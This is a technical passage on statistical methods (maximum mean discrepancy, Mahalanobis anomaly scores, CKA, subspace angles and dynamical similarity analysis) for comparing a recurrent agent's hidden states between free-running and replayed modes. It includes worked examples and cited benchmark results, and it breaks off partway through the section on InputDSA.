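A model that predicts spikes well when conditioned on recorded data may still be unstable when it runs freely. Suppose a model's expected spike count is 0.5 after a silent step, and each spike in the previous step multiplies this count by e (about 2.7). If the recording never has more than one spike per step, the expected count never exceeds 1.36 when the model is conditioned on the recording. In free running, three spikes in one step would raise the next expected count to about 10, and ten spikes would raise it to over 11,000.

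To prevent this, Arribas and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + α × MMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares real spike trains with ones the model generates. In some versions, the kernel depends on the model's internal activity instead of the spikes. The model receives both kinds of spike train, and the MMD compares the history terms they produce, so it measures how much internal activity differs between free-running and data-driven modes. This approach resembles Professor Forcing, but uses a kernel instead of a discriminator.

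They first tested the method on 50 artificial spike trains from a model with known weights. Minimising the MMD alone, with a kernel that can detect any difference, recovered the weights accurately, so this goal agrees with maximum likelihood when the model is correct. When the artificial data came from a process that the model could not reproduce, the MMD stayed above zero after a maximum-likelihood fit. Minimising it then gave different weights from that fit, so the two training goals can conflict in this case.

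Models fitted by maximum likelihood had runaway firing rates on two small real datasets, one from monkey premotor cortex and one from human cortex. Arribas and colleagues started from these models and added the MMD penalty, using the smallest α that brought the average firing rate within 10 per cent of the real one. This stabilised the models. A conventional penalty on large weights also stabilised them, but it reduced prediction accuracy more. It shrank the whole history filter, whereas the MMD penalty mainly reduced the effect of older spikes.

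They also fitted several versions to 50 trials recorded from a monkey's parietal cortex during a decision task, and generated 8,000 samples from each fitted model. With maximum likelihood, 4.4 per cent of samples ran away, with an average rate more than three times the highest in the data. With a kernel that compared the average history term, the figure was typically 0.1 per cent. No samples ran away when the kernel compared the history term's autocorrelation (how strongly its values at different times are related) and α was large, but the larger α made other statistics of the spike trains less accurate. The penalty could also improve prediction, as a kernel based on smoothed spike trains gave a higher likelihood on unseen trials than maximum likelihood did.

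The kernels based on internal activity compare only certain averages, so they can miss other differences. One version in effect compares the average firing rate the model predicts at each time step. The same approach would give zero for the one-unit agent's hidden state, because the free-running and replayed means are equal.

Even with a Gaussian kernel, MMD changes little when failures are rare. If 4.4 per cent of the one-unit agent's free-running states jumped to extreme values, the squared MMD between the original and altered sets would be at most 0.003, no matter how extreme the values. A few runaway episodes can matter a lot in practice, so researchers should count them separately.

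### When the two modes agree for the wrong reason

Arribas and colleagues warn that a model's free-running and data-driven modes can agree trivially if the model ignores spike history. If every history weight w is zero, the model makes the same predictions after recorded spikes as after its own, so the MMD between the modes is zero even though the model may describe the neuron badly. They therefore always combined MMDs based on internal activity with the prediction error. In the human dataset, the model with the conventional penalty had a lower MMD than the model trained to reduce the MMD.

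The same problem applies to agents that barely use their memory. Suppose the one-unit agent keeps none of its old state, so that h_t = o_t. In free running, its action still affects the next observation, so the state variance is 1/(1 - 0.25) = 1.333. In foreign replay, the variance is 1. The squared MMD falls from 0.044 to 0.004, although the agent has become less capable. If the foreign observations also had a variance of 1.333, the MMD would be zero.

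A low MMD is therefore reassuring only if the agent has been shown to use its memory. Researchers could report the MMD together with the agent's success on a task that requires memory, or the accuracy of a decoder for a cue that is no longer visible.

Failure to detect a difference is also weak evidence that the modes agree, because the sample may be too small to reveal one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes equivalence tests, in which the researcher sets a tolerance in advance and concludes that two distributions are close only if the data rule out a larger difference.

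### Why shuffling single time steps gives false alarms

The permutation test assumes that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that exchangeability gives the test its exact false-alarm rate. Successive hidden states aren't exchangeable, because they are correlated, and each episode covers only part of the range the agent would eventually visit. Two recordings of an unchanged agent can therefore differ more than two random selections from the pooled states.

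Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured how serious the problem is by comparing samples from identical distributions. Every detected difference was therefore a false alarm, and the intended false-alarm rate was 5 per cent. Some samples came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm whose successive outputs are correlated, and others were artificial sounds whose waveform changed slowly.

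| Samples compared | False alarms when shuffling single samples | False alarms with the wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 4% | 1 to 7% |
| Independent and Gibbs sampler | 53% | 5 to 11% |
| Two Gibbs samplers | 68% | 6 to 11% |
| Two sounds | 97 to 99.5% | 11 to 15% |

The wild bootstrap leaves every sample in place and multiplies its contribution to the MMD by a random number. The random numbers change slowly over time, so neighbouring samples get similar ones:

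W_t = e^(-1/L) W_(t-1) + √(1 - e^(-2/L)) ε_t

where ε_t is standard normal noise and L sets how long the similarity lasts. With L = 20, as in these experiments, successive values have a correlation of 0.95. Repeating this with new random numbers shows how much the MMD varies by chance when samples are correlated. The false-alarm rate for the sounds was still above 5 per cent, but it fell as the recordings got longer. The test's power also improved, from 60 per cent with the shortest recordings to 99.5 per cent with the longest.

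For agents with many independent episodes, shuffling the mode labels of whole episodes is simpler, as in the classifier test. The number of episodes then limits how small the p-value can be. With three episodes per mode, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two modes gives the same MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With four per mode, it is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least four episodes per mode.

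Correlation also biases the estimate. In the one-unit agent's foreign replay, neighbouring states have a mean similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.39 for unrelated states. Pairs from the same episode therefore raise the similarity within each set and make the modes look more different than they are. Leaving out these pairs and each state's similarity to itself removes the bias.

Another option is to keep only states far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. In the one-unit agent, the correlation between states falls below 0.05 after 3 steps in free running and after 14 in foreign replay. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020) estimate the necessary gap from data in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*. They take two states a fixed number of steps apart from each of many independent recordings, test whether the two are related, and lengthen the gap until they detect no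 relation. Both sets of states then need the longer of the two systems' gaps.

They tried this on motion-sensor recordings of 35 people walking with and without a knee brace. The dependence mostly disappeared after about five footsteps. They kept one measurement every four seconds, or 25 per recording, although they had estimated that six seconds would be better. They then gave each recording the label of the other recording with the smallest MMD from it. These labels were correct for 95.7 per cent of recordings, compared with 92.5 per cent for the better of two linear classifiers that used hand-picked features.

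The method assumes that the distribution of states doesn't change over time, which is a poor fit for an agent whose hidden state resets at the start of each episode. It also fails if the dependence between states never fades. If an agent remembers a cue throughout an episode, its hidden states stay related however far apart they are, so only different episodes provide independent samples.

### Large hidden states

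Reddi and colleagues showed that the test loses power as the number of dimensions grows, if the total difference stays the same. In one of their experiments, a single dimension had a variance of 4 in one set and 1 in the other, while the other dimensions were identical. The test detected this difference less often as they added dimensions, whatever the kernel width.

The effect can be large in an agent of ordinary size. Suppose a hidden state has 64 independent units, one of which behaves like the one-unit agent while the others have a variance of 1 in both modes. With the kernel width set to the median distance between states, about 11.4, the squared MMD is about 0.00007, compared with 0.044 for the affected unit alone at a width of 1. Random variation in the estimate shrinks by less, so the test would need roughly 80 times as many independent states to detect the shift equally well. Keeping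 a width of 1 would be far worse, because almost no two states would count as similar.

Gretton and colleagues reported good results with MMD in up to 2,500 dimensions. Reddi and colleagues explain that in experiments where every dimension shifts, each added dimension increases the total difference. MMD on a full hidden state is therefore well suited to shifts that affect many units. If replay might change only a few, researchers can also test each unit separately and correct for the number of tests, though this would miss changes that appear only in how units vary together.

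### Pooled states, single time steps and short windows

Pooling the states from all time steps gives the most data but ignores when each state occurred. Suppose a unit is at 1 in the first half of every free-running episode and at -1 in the second half, and replay reverses this order. The pooled sets are identical, so the MMD is zero.

Computing the MMD separately at each time step reveals the difference and shows when a shift begins. If the one-unit agent starts from zero in both modes, the squared MMD is 0 at step 1, 0.009 at step 2 and 0.034 at step 5, then levels off at 0.044. Each episode contributes one state per time step, so the states in a single comparison are independent if the episodes are. However, each estimate uses fewer states, and about 10 out of 200 time steps will exceed the 5 per cent threshold by chance. To account for these chance results, researchers can shuffle whole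 episodes many times, record the largest MMD at any time step after each shuffle, and compare the largest MMD in the unshuffled data with those maxima.

Neither approach detects a change that affects only the order of the states. Suppose the foreign noise has a variance of 0.396 instead of 1. The one-unit agent's replayed states then settle at a variance of 0.396/0.36 ≈ 1.099, the same as in free running, and the MMD is zero once both modes have settled. But the correlation between neighbouring states is 0.8 in replay and 0.3 in free running.

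Treating short windows of successive states as single observations solves this problem. For windows of two states, (h_t, h_(t+1)), and a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD is 0.018. Chwialkowski and colleagues used windows in their sound experiments, where each observation was a full period of 20 audio samples. Longer windows can detect changes over longer times, but they add dimensions. A window of 10 steps from a 64-unit network has 640 dimensions, so a change in only a few of them is harder to detect.

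Computation grows with the square of the number of states. With 100 episodes of 200 steps in each mode, a researcher has 40,000 states and about 800 million pairs. For pooled states, the researcher can compute the average similarity between each pair of episodes once and reuse these averages in every permutation. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) offers a faster approximate test for large samples, but shuffling single states would still give false alarms.

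## Anomaly detectors for reinforcement-learning agents: Mahalanobis scores

The Mahalanobis distance scores each state by how many standard deviations it lies from the centre of a reference set. Researchers can use the free-running states as the reference and score each replayed state against them. This shows which replayed states are unusual, which maximum mean discrepancy can't do because it compares whole sets of states. Published work on reinforcement-learning agents mostly uses Mahalanobis scores in anomaly detectors, which flag conditions unlike those an agent trained in.

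### Distance in standard deviations

Let μ be the mean of the free-running states and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. The squared score of a state h is

M² = (h - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h - μ)

The formula is equivalent to dividing the state's deviation along each eigenvector of Σ by the standard deviation in that direction, squaring the results and adding them up. The components of free-running states along these eigenvectors are uncorrelated.

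Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where both units rise together, and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The states (1, 1) and (1, -1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis scores are 2/1.9 = 1.05 and 2/0.1 = 20.

If the free-running states are normally distributed over d units, M² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose average is d. For a single unit, M² exceeds 3.84 (1.96²) in the 5 per cent of states that lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean.

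In the one-unit agent, the squared Mahalanobis score is M² = h²/1.099. It averages 1 in free running and 2.778/1.099 = 2.53 in foreign replay. A threshold of M² = 3.84 flags states more than 2.05 from zero, which make up 5 per cent of free-running states and 22 per cent of replayed ones.

The threshold therefore misses most of the replayed states. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a random replayed state scores higher than a random free-running one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The one-unit agent's AUROC is 0.64. Averaging M² over 20 successive steps improves detection greatly, catching about 65 per cent of the replayed stretches, again with 5 per cent false alarms.

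### Shifts that leave the score low

A low score means only that a state lies near the centre of the reference. Suppose the foreign noise has a variance of 0.04 instead of 1. The one-unit agent's replayed states settle at a variance of 0.111, a tenth of the free-running value. Their average M² is 0.10, and the threshold flags almost none of them. Each state looks normal on its own, although the distribution has narrowed sharply. The squared MMD at a kernel width of 1 is 0.118, compared with 0.044 for the original foreign replay.

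Researchers can also detect the collapse from the average score if they treat values well below 1 as a warning. In a larger network, they can even detect a single state that is suspiciously close to the mean by setting a minimum score. With 64 independent units, 95 per cent of free-running states have an M² between 44 and 88, so a state exactly at the mean, with a score of 0, is extremely unusual.

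Changes in the order of states are harder to detect. Foreign noise of variance 0.396 changes only the correlation between the one-unit agent's successive states, so M² has the same distribution in both modes. Scoring pairs of successive states as two-dimensional vectors barely helps. The average M² falls from 2 in free-running mode to 1.67 in replay, and a threshold that flags 5 per cent of free-running pairs flags about 4 per cent of replayed ones.

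Detectors can instead score longer stretches of observations. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) introduced DEXTER, which extracts time-series features from an agent's observations and checks them for unusual values.

### A separate reference for each action

The Mahalanobis score works best when the reference vectors form one roughly elliptical cloud, but an agent's internal states often form several. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes vectors from the second-to-last layer of a policy network trained with PPO and groups them by action. It then fits a normal distribution to each group, with a separate mean and covariance.

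Using a separate reference for each action can reveal anomalies that a single reference misses. Suppose a feature averages -3 when the agent turns left and 3 when it turns right, with a variance of 1 in each case. If the agent makes both turns equally often, a single reference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. A feature value of 0 then scores 0, although the agent hardly ever produces it. The same value scores 9 against either action's own distribution.

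Actions may be the wrong way to group a recurrent agent's states. In the corridor of a T-shaped maze, the agent moves forward after either cue, so the states for both cues fall into the same group. A state halfway between those for one cue and those for the other would look normal, even though it could mean that the agent has lost the cue. A separate reference for each cue would flag it.

The 2021 paper also describes a robust version, which uses the minimum covariance determinant to prevent a few bad recordings from inflating the covariance. This method looks for the most compact subset of the reference states, estimates the mean and covariance from that subset, and corrects for its compactness.

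Suppose a fault in the recording program sets 5 per cent of the one-unit agent's reference states to 10. The reference mean rises to 0.5 and the variance to 5.79, so the squared score of a state of 3 falls from 8.2 to 1.1. A robust estimate would largely ignore the faulty states, but it may also exclude rare valid states. If an agent spends 4 per cent of its time at a junction, the robust reference may leave those states out, causing the detector to flag every visit to the junction.

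The experiments cover three kinds of abnormal state in Atari games: random disturbances, adversarial changes designed to mislead the network, and out-of-distribution states, which fall outside the training conditions. The paper reports that the detectors were effective. The published version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024), calls the method MDX and extends the tests to classical control tasks and driving scenarios. These experiments support using internal features to recognise abnormal inputs, but they don't test replay, where the inputs are ordinary and only the link between the agent's actions and observations has changed.

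### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared a Mahalanobis detector with seven others on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight observed variables and four engine actions. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of one trained agent, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and every fault began at step 166.

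The table gives averages over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and an episode without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next observation from the current one and the action | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a moving window | 0.839 | 49 |
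| Kernel density | Rarity of the state | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance among several predictive models | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis | Standard deviations from the mean | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which nearby trajectories separate | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from a reference | 0.495 | 146 |

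The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC varied sharply by fault. It was 0.981 when the fault shifted and widened the distribution of observations, and 0.889 when an engine control got stuck. Given the overall average, the mean for the other seven faults was only about 0.57. Mittag and colleagues list the method's main limits as its sensitivity to errors in the covariance and its assumption of a roughly elliptical distribution.

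Another limit is that a state can be normal in itself but occur at the wrong moment. One fault replaced each observation with one from up to 10 steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues note that detectors which score each state on its own cannot detect this fault, because the delayed observations still come from the normal range. PEDM did best, with an AUROC of 0.697, because it can compare an observation with the action and the observation that follows.

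A detector can also do well on AUROC but poorly on delay, or the reverse. PEDM generally scored faulty states above normal ones, but it raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest in its normal validation data, so it often raised none until late in the episode. The Mahalanobis detector was the second fastest, but to catch 95 per cent of the faulty states it would have to flag 74 per cent of the normal ones.

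### Scores that drift during normal episodes

Mittag and colleagues also tested the detectors on normal episodes, labelling every step after 166 as faulty. Five detectors, including Mahalanobis, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68, and Lyapunov divergence reached 0.81. Even without a fault, the detectors' scores tended to be higher later in the episode. Comparing the steps before and after a fault would wrongly count this drift as a detection.

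The figures in the table avoid the problem because each score after the fault is compared with the score at the same step of a normal episode with the same seed. This correction reduced the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.90 to 0.54. The results come from one environment and one trained policy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the drift recurs in a larger study by the same researchers.

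That study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), covers fifteen detectors, six environments and ten trained policies per environment. Eight detectors flagged faults in normal episodes under the early-against-late comparison. In a pilot with one policy and the same comparison, adding the agent's action to the detector's input seemed to improve the AUROC by 0.09. With matched time steps and all the policies, the improvement was 0.010.

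As with the classifier test, a comparison of free running with replay should therefore use scores from the same time steps.

### Switching controllers on a score

A Mahalanobis score can also determine whether an agent keeps control. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, combine a learned policy with a slower but more adaptable controller to tune the 22 magnets of a simulated particle accelerator. The learned policy acts while the squared score is at or below a threshold, and the other controller acts otherwise.

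The score depends on the shape of the beam. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, reduces each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three. Saxena and Scheinker trained it on 680,000 normal profiles. Their reference was a standard normal distribution in three dimensions, so the score is the distance from zero. When they moved one magnet by up to a metre, the compressed profiles gradually moved out of the normal region. The score was roughly 2 to 4 in the centre of that region and rose to about 5 or 6 at the largest displacements.

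These values fit a standard normal distribution poorly. If they are squared scores, 17 per cent of states drawn from that distribution would exceed 5, so a threshold of 5 would cause many false alarms. If they are unsquared, the average under that distribution would be about 1.6, well below the reported range. The poor fit may be because training gave a weight of only 0.001 to the term that pulls the compressed profiles towards a standard normal distribution. It would be safer to estimate the mean and covariance from the compressed profiles themselves, an option that Saxena and Scheinker describe.

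They recommend calibrating the threshold. With a lower threshold, the system switches away from the learned policy earlier. Their results show that the score responds to the moving magnet, but not how well the switching controller keeps the beam on course. They leave closed-loop tests with more kinds of disturbance to future work.

A recurrent policy that continues to receive observations while the other controller acts is in foreign replay, and its hidden state may look abnormal for that reason alone. In the one-unit agent, the average squared score would rise from 1 to 2.53 without any fault. A switch that relied on the hidden state could therefore keep the other controller in charge after the original problem had passed.

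### Which vector to score

None of these experiments applies the score to a recurrent hidden state:

| Work | Vector scored with the Mahalanobis distance | Network that chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| MDX, 2021 version | Features from the second-to-last layer | Policy network with no recurrent layer described |
| OOD-RL-Bench | Observations or transitions | Feedforward value network |
| Accelerator controller | Compressed observations from a separate autoencoder | Learned policy that receives the beam profile |

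Observation scores cannot replace hidden-state scores. If a self-replay starts from the wrong hidden state, the observations are identical to the originals, so their scores don't change. In the one-unit agent's foreign replay, the observations score as more normal than those in free running. Their variance is 1, compared with 1.275 in free running, so their average squared score is 0.78. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of free-running observations flags only 2.7 per cent of the foreign ones. The hidden states in the same replay have an average squared score of 2.53.

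Conversely, a disturbance may push the observations far outside their normal range without changing the hidden state if the network ignores the affected input. Recording Mahalanobis scores for both observations and hidden states helps to locate a shift.

### Estimating the reference from few episodes

A covariance matrix for 64 units contains 2,080 distinct entries, and researchers may have only a few dozen episodes to estimate them from. With 64 or fewer independent states, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so M² is undefined. Even a larger sample can give very misleading scores.

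Suppose researchers estimate the mean and covariance from 200 independent free-running states of 64 units. Those states average an M² of 63.7, close to the theoretical 64. New free-running states from the same agent average 95.5, because the estimated covariance fits the original sample too closely. The chi-squared threshold for 5 per cent false alarms is 83.7, so it would flag most of these new states even though they are normal. A researcher who compared the original sample with a replay would report a large shift even if replay had no effect.

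Researchers should set the threshold using free-running episodes that they did not use to estimate the mean and covariance. Zhang et al. offer a version based on conformal inference, which ranks scores from anomaly-free data instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution. For example, with 99 held-out scores and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

Successive hidden states are not exchangeable, so researchers should take one score per episode, such as its highest M², and compare episodes of the same length. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent then requires at least 19 held-out episodes. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest of their scores.

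**Shrinkage.** With a small sample, the estimated variance is often too small in some directions, and dividing by it inflates the score. Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variances and no correlations. If the estimated variances are 4, 1 and 0.01, giving them a weight of 0.9 and their average a weight of 0.1 changes them to 3.77, 1.07 and 0.18. A deviation of 0.5 in the last direction then contributes 1.4 to M² instead of 25.

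OOD-RL-Bench achieves a similar effect by adding a small constant to the variance in every direction. This makes real shifts harder to detect in directions with little variance. For example, if the variance of 0.01 was correct, the deviation of 0.5 was a real shift of five standard deviations.

**Projection.** MDX keeps only the leading principal components, which are the directions with the most variance. The 2021 version keeps 50. This leaves fewer variances to estimate, but the directions it discards may contain the shift. In the two-unit example, keeping only the leading component reduces the squared score of (1, -1) from 20 to zero. Researchers should choose the number of components from free-running data and check whether other choices change the result.

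A reference distribution pooled over whole episodes can hide a shift when hidden states change systematically with time step or task phase. Suppose one unit rises steadily from 0 to 10 during an episode, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the whole episode, its mean is 5 and its variance is 8.58. A replayed value of 8 halfway through has a squared Mahalanobis score of 1.05 against the pooled reference, but 36 against free-running states from the same step, which have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.25.

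A full covariance matrix for every time step requires far more data. With 30 episodes, each step has only 30 states. In the larger study, Mittag and colleagues instead calibrated the score itself, estimating only its mean and standard deviation at each step:

z_t = |score_t - mean_t| / standard deviation_t

The absolute value means unusually low scores count as well as high ones. The researchers estimated these profiles from normal episodes and set the alarm threshold on separate ones. They applied the calibration to a model of how observations change after each action, but it would work equally well with M². At a moderate fault severity, calibrating by time step raised their detector's AUROC by 0.009, and averaging over 20 steps raised it by 0.040.

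When episodes unfold at different speeds, researchers can group hidden states by task phase instead of time step, using phases such as before the cue, in the corridor or at the junction. One agent may reach a junction at step 20 and another at step 35, so a reference for step 30 would mix corridor and junction states. The phase labels should come from the agent's position or the cue, which mean the same thing in both free-running and replayed modes.

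## Comparing subspaces and dynamics: CKA and InputDSA

Distances between states, MMD and Mahalanobis scores all assume that each unit plays the same role in both recordings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't assume this, so it can compare different networks, but it requires states matched one to one. When both recordings come from the same network, researchers can compare the directions in which the states vary, without matching individual states. InputDSA, published in 2026, compares the rule that produces each new state from the previous state and the input. It is the most relevant of the three methods to replay, because replay changes the inputs but not the rule.

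### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Put the hidden states from one recording in a matrix X, with a row for each state and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the other recording to get Y. With a linear kernel,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

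where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit in the first recording and a unit in the second. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. If each recording has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two.

CKA can also be computed from the similarities between states. The matrix XXᵀ has an entry for each pair of states in the first recording, and YYᵀ has one for each pair in the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It can therefore compare networks with different numbers of units, and the order of the units doesn't affect the result.

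CKA stays the same when all the states are rotated together or multiplied by the same number, but it changes when one direction is stretched more than another. For example, if a recording has two independent units, each with a variance of 1, and a second recording is identical except that one unit's values are tripled, the CKA between them is (1 + 9)/(√2 × √82) = 0.78.

Some older measures are also unaffected by uneven stretching, because they give the same result after any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no such measure is meaningful when the representations have more dimensions than there are data points. For example, an invertible linear transformation can turn 50 linearly independent states from 64 units into any other 50 linearly independent states, so these measures would give every pair of such recordings the same similarity score.

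### Which states to match

Each row of X must describe the same situation as the corresponding row of Y. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the standard setting, in which both networks process the same list of inputs and each row holds the response to one input. Free running and foreign replay do not provide a shared list of inputs.

In the one-unit agent, states from a free-running episode and an unrelated foreign replay are independent, so matching them by clock time gives a squared correlation close to zero. CKA averages about 0.002 over 1,000 steps, even though both sets of states lie along the same single dimension. Bad matching alone can therefore produce a low score. If the second set is instead a copy of the first at half the amplitude, CKA is exactly 1, because it does not detect the change in scale.

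Replaying the same sequence from a different starting state produces states that can be validly paired with the originals. Suppose the one-unit agent replays many recorded sequences from a starting state of zero, and each row holds one sequence's state at a given step. CKA between the original and replayed states is 0.50 after one step, 0.90 after five and 0.99 after ten. For a single network, the per-timestep distance is a stricter test because it also detects changes in scale. CKA is more useful for comparing two checkpoints or two separately trained agents on one foreign sequence, since their units may not correspond.

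To compare free running with foreign replay, researchers can average the hidden states at each combination of position and heading, such as facing north in a particular square, and use each average as one row. But the averages also depend on what happened earlier. If half of the free-running visits to a square follow a left cue, and nearly all the replayed visits do, the averages will differ even if the agent encodes the square and the cue the same way in both conditions. Grouping the visits by cue as well would fix this but leave fewer visits per row.

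### Small samples and outliers

Averaging leaves few rows, which makes CKA too high. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of units grows relative to the number of samples. For two unrelated recordings with 64 independent units of equal variance, the expected values are roughly these:

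| Matched rows | CKA between unrelated recordings |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

A maze with 25 squares and four headings provides at most 100 rows, so a score of 0.4 would not be evidence of similarity. The same paper describes a debiased CKA that corrects this problem and ranges from -1 to 1. Correlation between successive hidden states further reduces the effective number of rows.

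Researchers also need to report which version of CKA they used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that CKA values for the same data vary with the kernel, the estimator and whether the result is a score or an angle. The score of 0.78, for example, is 0.67 radians as an angle, and identical recordings have an angle of 0 instead of a score of 1.

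A few extreme states can dominate a CKA score. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared sets of representations with copies that had 2 per cent of their points disturbed. As the disturbances grew, CKA fell almost to zero, although the other 98 per cent of points were identical. The paper recommends its own ordinal measures, whose error depends on the proportion of outliers and not on their size.

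Even one bad row can have this effect. Suppose two recordings of the one-unit agent contain the same 1,000 states, except that one value is 1 in the first recording and 100 in the second. This difference lowers CKA from 1 to 0.12. If two unrelated recordings, one free-running and one replayed, both have a faulty value of 100 at the same step, CKA rises from almost zero to about 0.70. Computing CKA with and without the most extreme rows would reveal both problems.

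A low CKA score does not mean that the agent would behave differently, either. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that they could often change CKA easily without much effect on the models' behavior.

### Comparing subspaces without matched states

If the free-running and replayed modes use the same network, a direction in hidden-state space corresponds to the same combination of units in both. Researchers can then find the leading principal components of each mode's states separately and compare the subspaces they span, without pairing individual states across modes.

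Principal angles measure how far one subspace is tilted from the other. Let the columns of U be unit-length, perpendicular directions that span the free-running subspace, and let V do the same for replay. If the singular values of UᵀV are σ_1, σ_2 and so on, the angles are

θ_i = arccos(σ_i)

An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction. If every angle is 90°, they share none.

A related measure is the share of the replayed states' variance that lies in the free-running subspace. Suppose a network has two units, and its free-running states have a variance of 4 along the first unit and 0.25 along the second. In replay, the same pattern is rotated by 30 degrees, so the principal angle between the leading directions is 30 degrees. The leading free-running direction accounts for 4/4.25 = 94 per cent of the variance in free running, but only (4 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25)/4.25 = 72 per cent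 in replay.

The captured share is the safer measure when several directions have similar variances. If the two units had variances of 1.01 and 1 in both modes, the leading direction would depend mostly on chance, so two samples from an unchanged agent could give any angle up to 90 degrees. Any direction would still capture about half the variance. Researchers should therefore also compute both measures between sets of free-running episodes as a baseline. For a large network, another useful baseline is the share that a random subspace would capture, which averages 16 per cent for ten directions out of 64.

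The result also depends on which mode supplies the subspace. Suppose the free-running states vary equally in two directions and the replayed states vary in only one of them. The free-running subspace captures all the replay variance, while the replay subspace captures half the free-running variance. Reporting only the first figure would hide that the replayed states vary in fewer directions.

Neither measure detects a change in the scale or average of the states if they stay in the same subspace. The one-unit agent has only one direction, so the angle is always 0° and the captured share is always 100 per cent, even though the variance under foreign replay is two and a half times as large. Both measures also ignore the order of the states.

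### Comparing how states change

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how each state leads to the next. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, designed it for recurrent networks whose states have different shapes but follow the same dynamics. The method first extends each state with those from several previous steps, because a nonlinear system often behaves more like a linear one in this larger space. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next extended state x_(t+1) from the current one:

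x_(t+1) = A x_t

Finally, it compares the matrices of two systems, after finding the rotation C that brings them closest together:

DSA distance = smallest possible ‖C A_1 Cᵀ - A_2‖

In one experiment, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks to remember the last pulse, 1 or -1, on each of three input channels, then tested them all on the same 64 input sequences. Comparing trajectory shapes separated the networks by architecture, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero. The near-zero distances are correct because all the networks solve the task with the same arrangement of eight stable states.

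In another test, Ostrow and colleagues took three kinds of system with different dynamics and tuned the inputs so that the average trajectories looked the same. Comparing shapes could no longer separate the systems reliably, but a classifier based on DSA distances identified them almost perfectly, because random noise within each trial still revealed how each system responded to small disturbances.

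Replay presents the opposite problem, with the same network but different inputs. DSA can then mistake one system for two, because its model has no term for the input. The table gives the factor that best predicts the next state of the one-unit agent from the current state alone, and the result when the fit includes the observation:

| Recording | Factor without the observation | Factors with the observation (old state, observation) |
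|---|---|---|
| Free running | 0.3 | 0.8, 1 |
| Foreign replay, independent observations | 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| Foreign replay, successive observations correlated at 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.8, 1 |

If the fit leaves out the observation, the distance between free running and the first replay is 0.5, although the weights are the same. The two replays also differ from each other. Adding earlier states to the fit, as DSA does, would not help, because the fit for the second replay would then contain two factors, 0.8 from the agent and 0.5 from the observation sequence.

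The free-running value of 0.3 is still meaningful as the joint factor for the agent and its environment. Researchers studying that joint system could use plain DSA, but those who want to know whether the network has changed need to account for the input.

### InputDSA

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, added the input u_t to the model:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t

The intrinsic operator A describes how the current state affects the next one, and the input operator B describes how the input enters it. For two systems, the method first builds a matrix K for each:

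K = (B, AB, A²B, ...)

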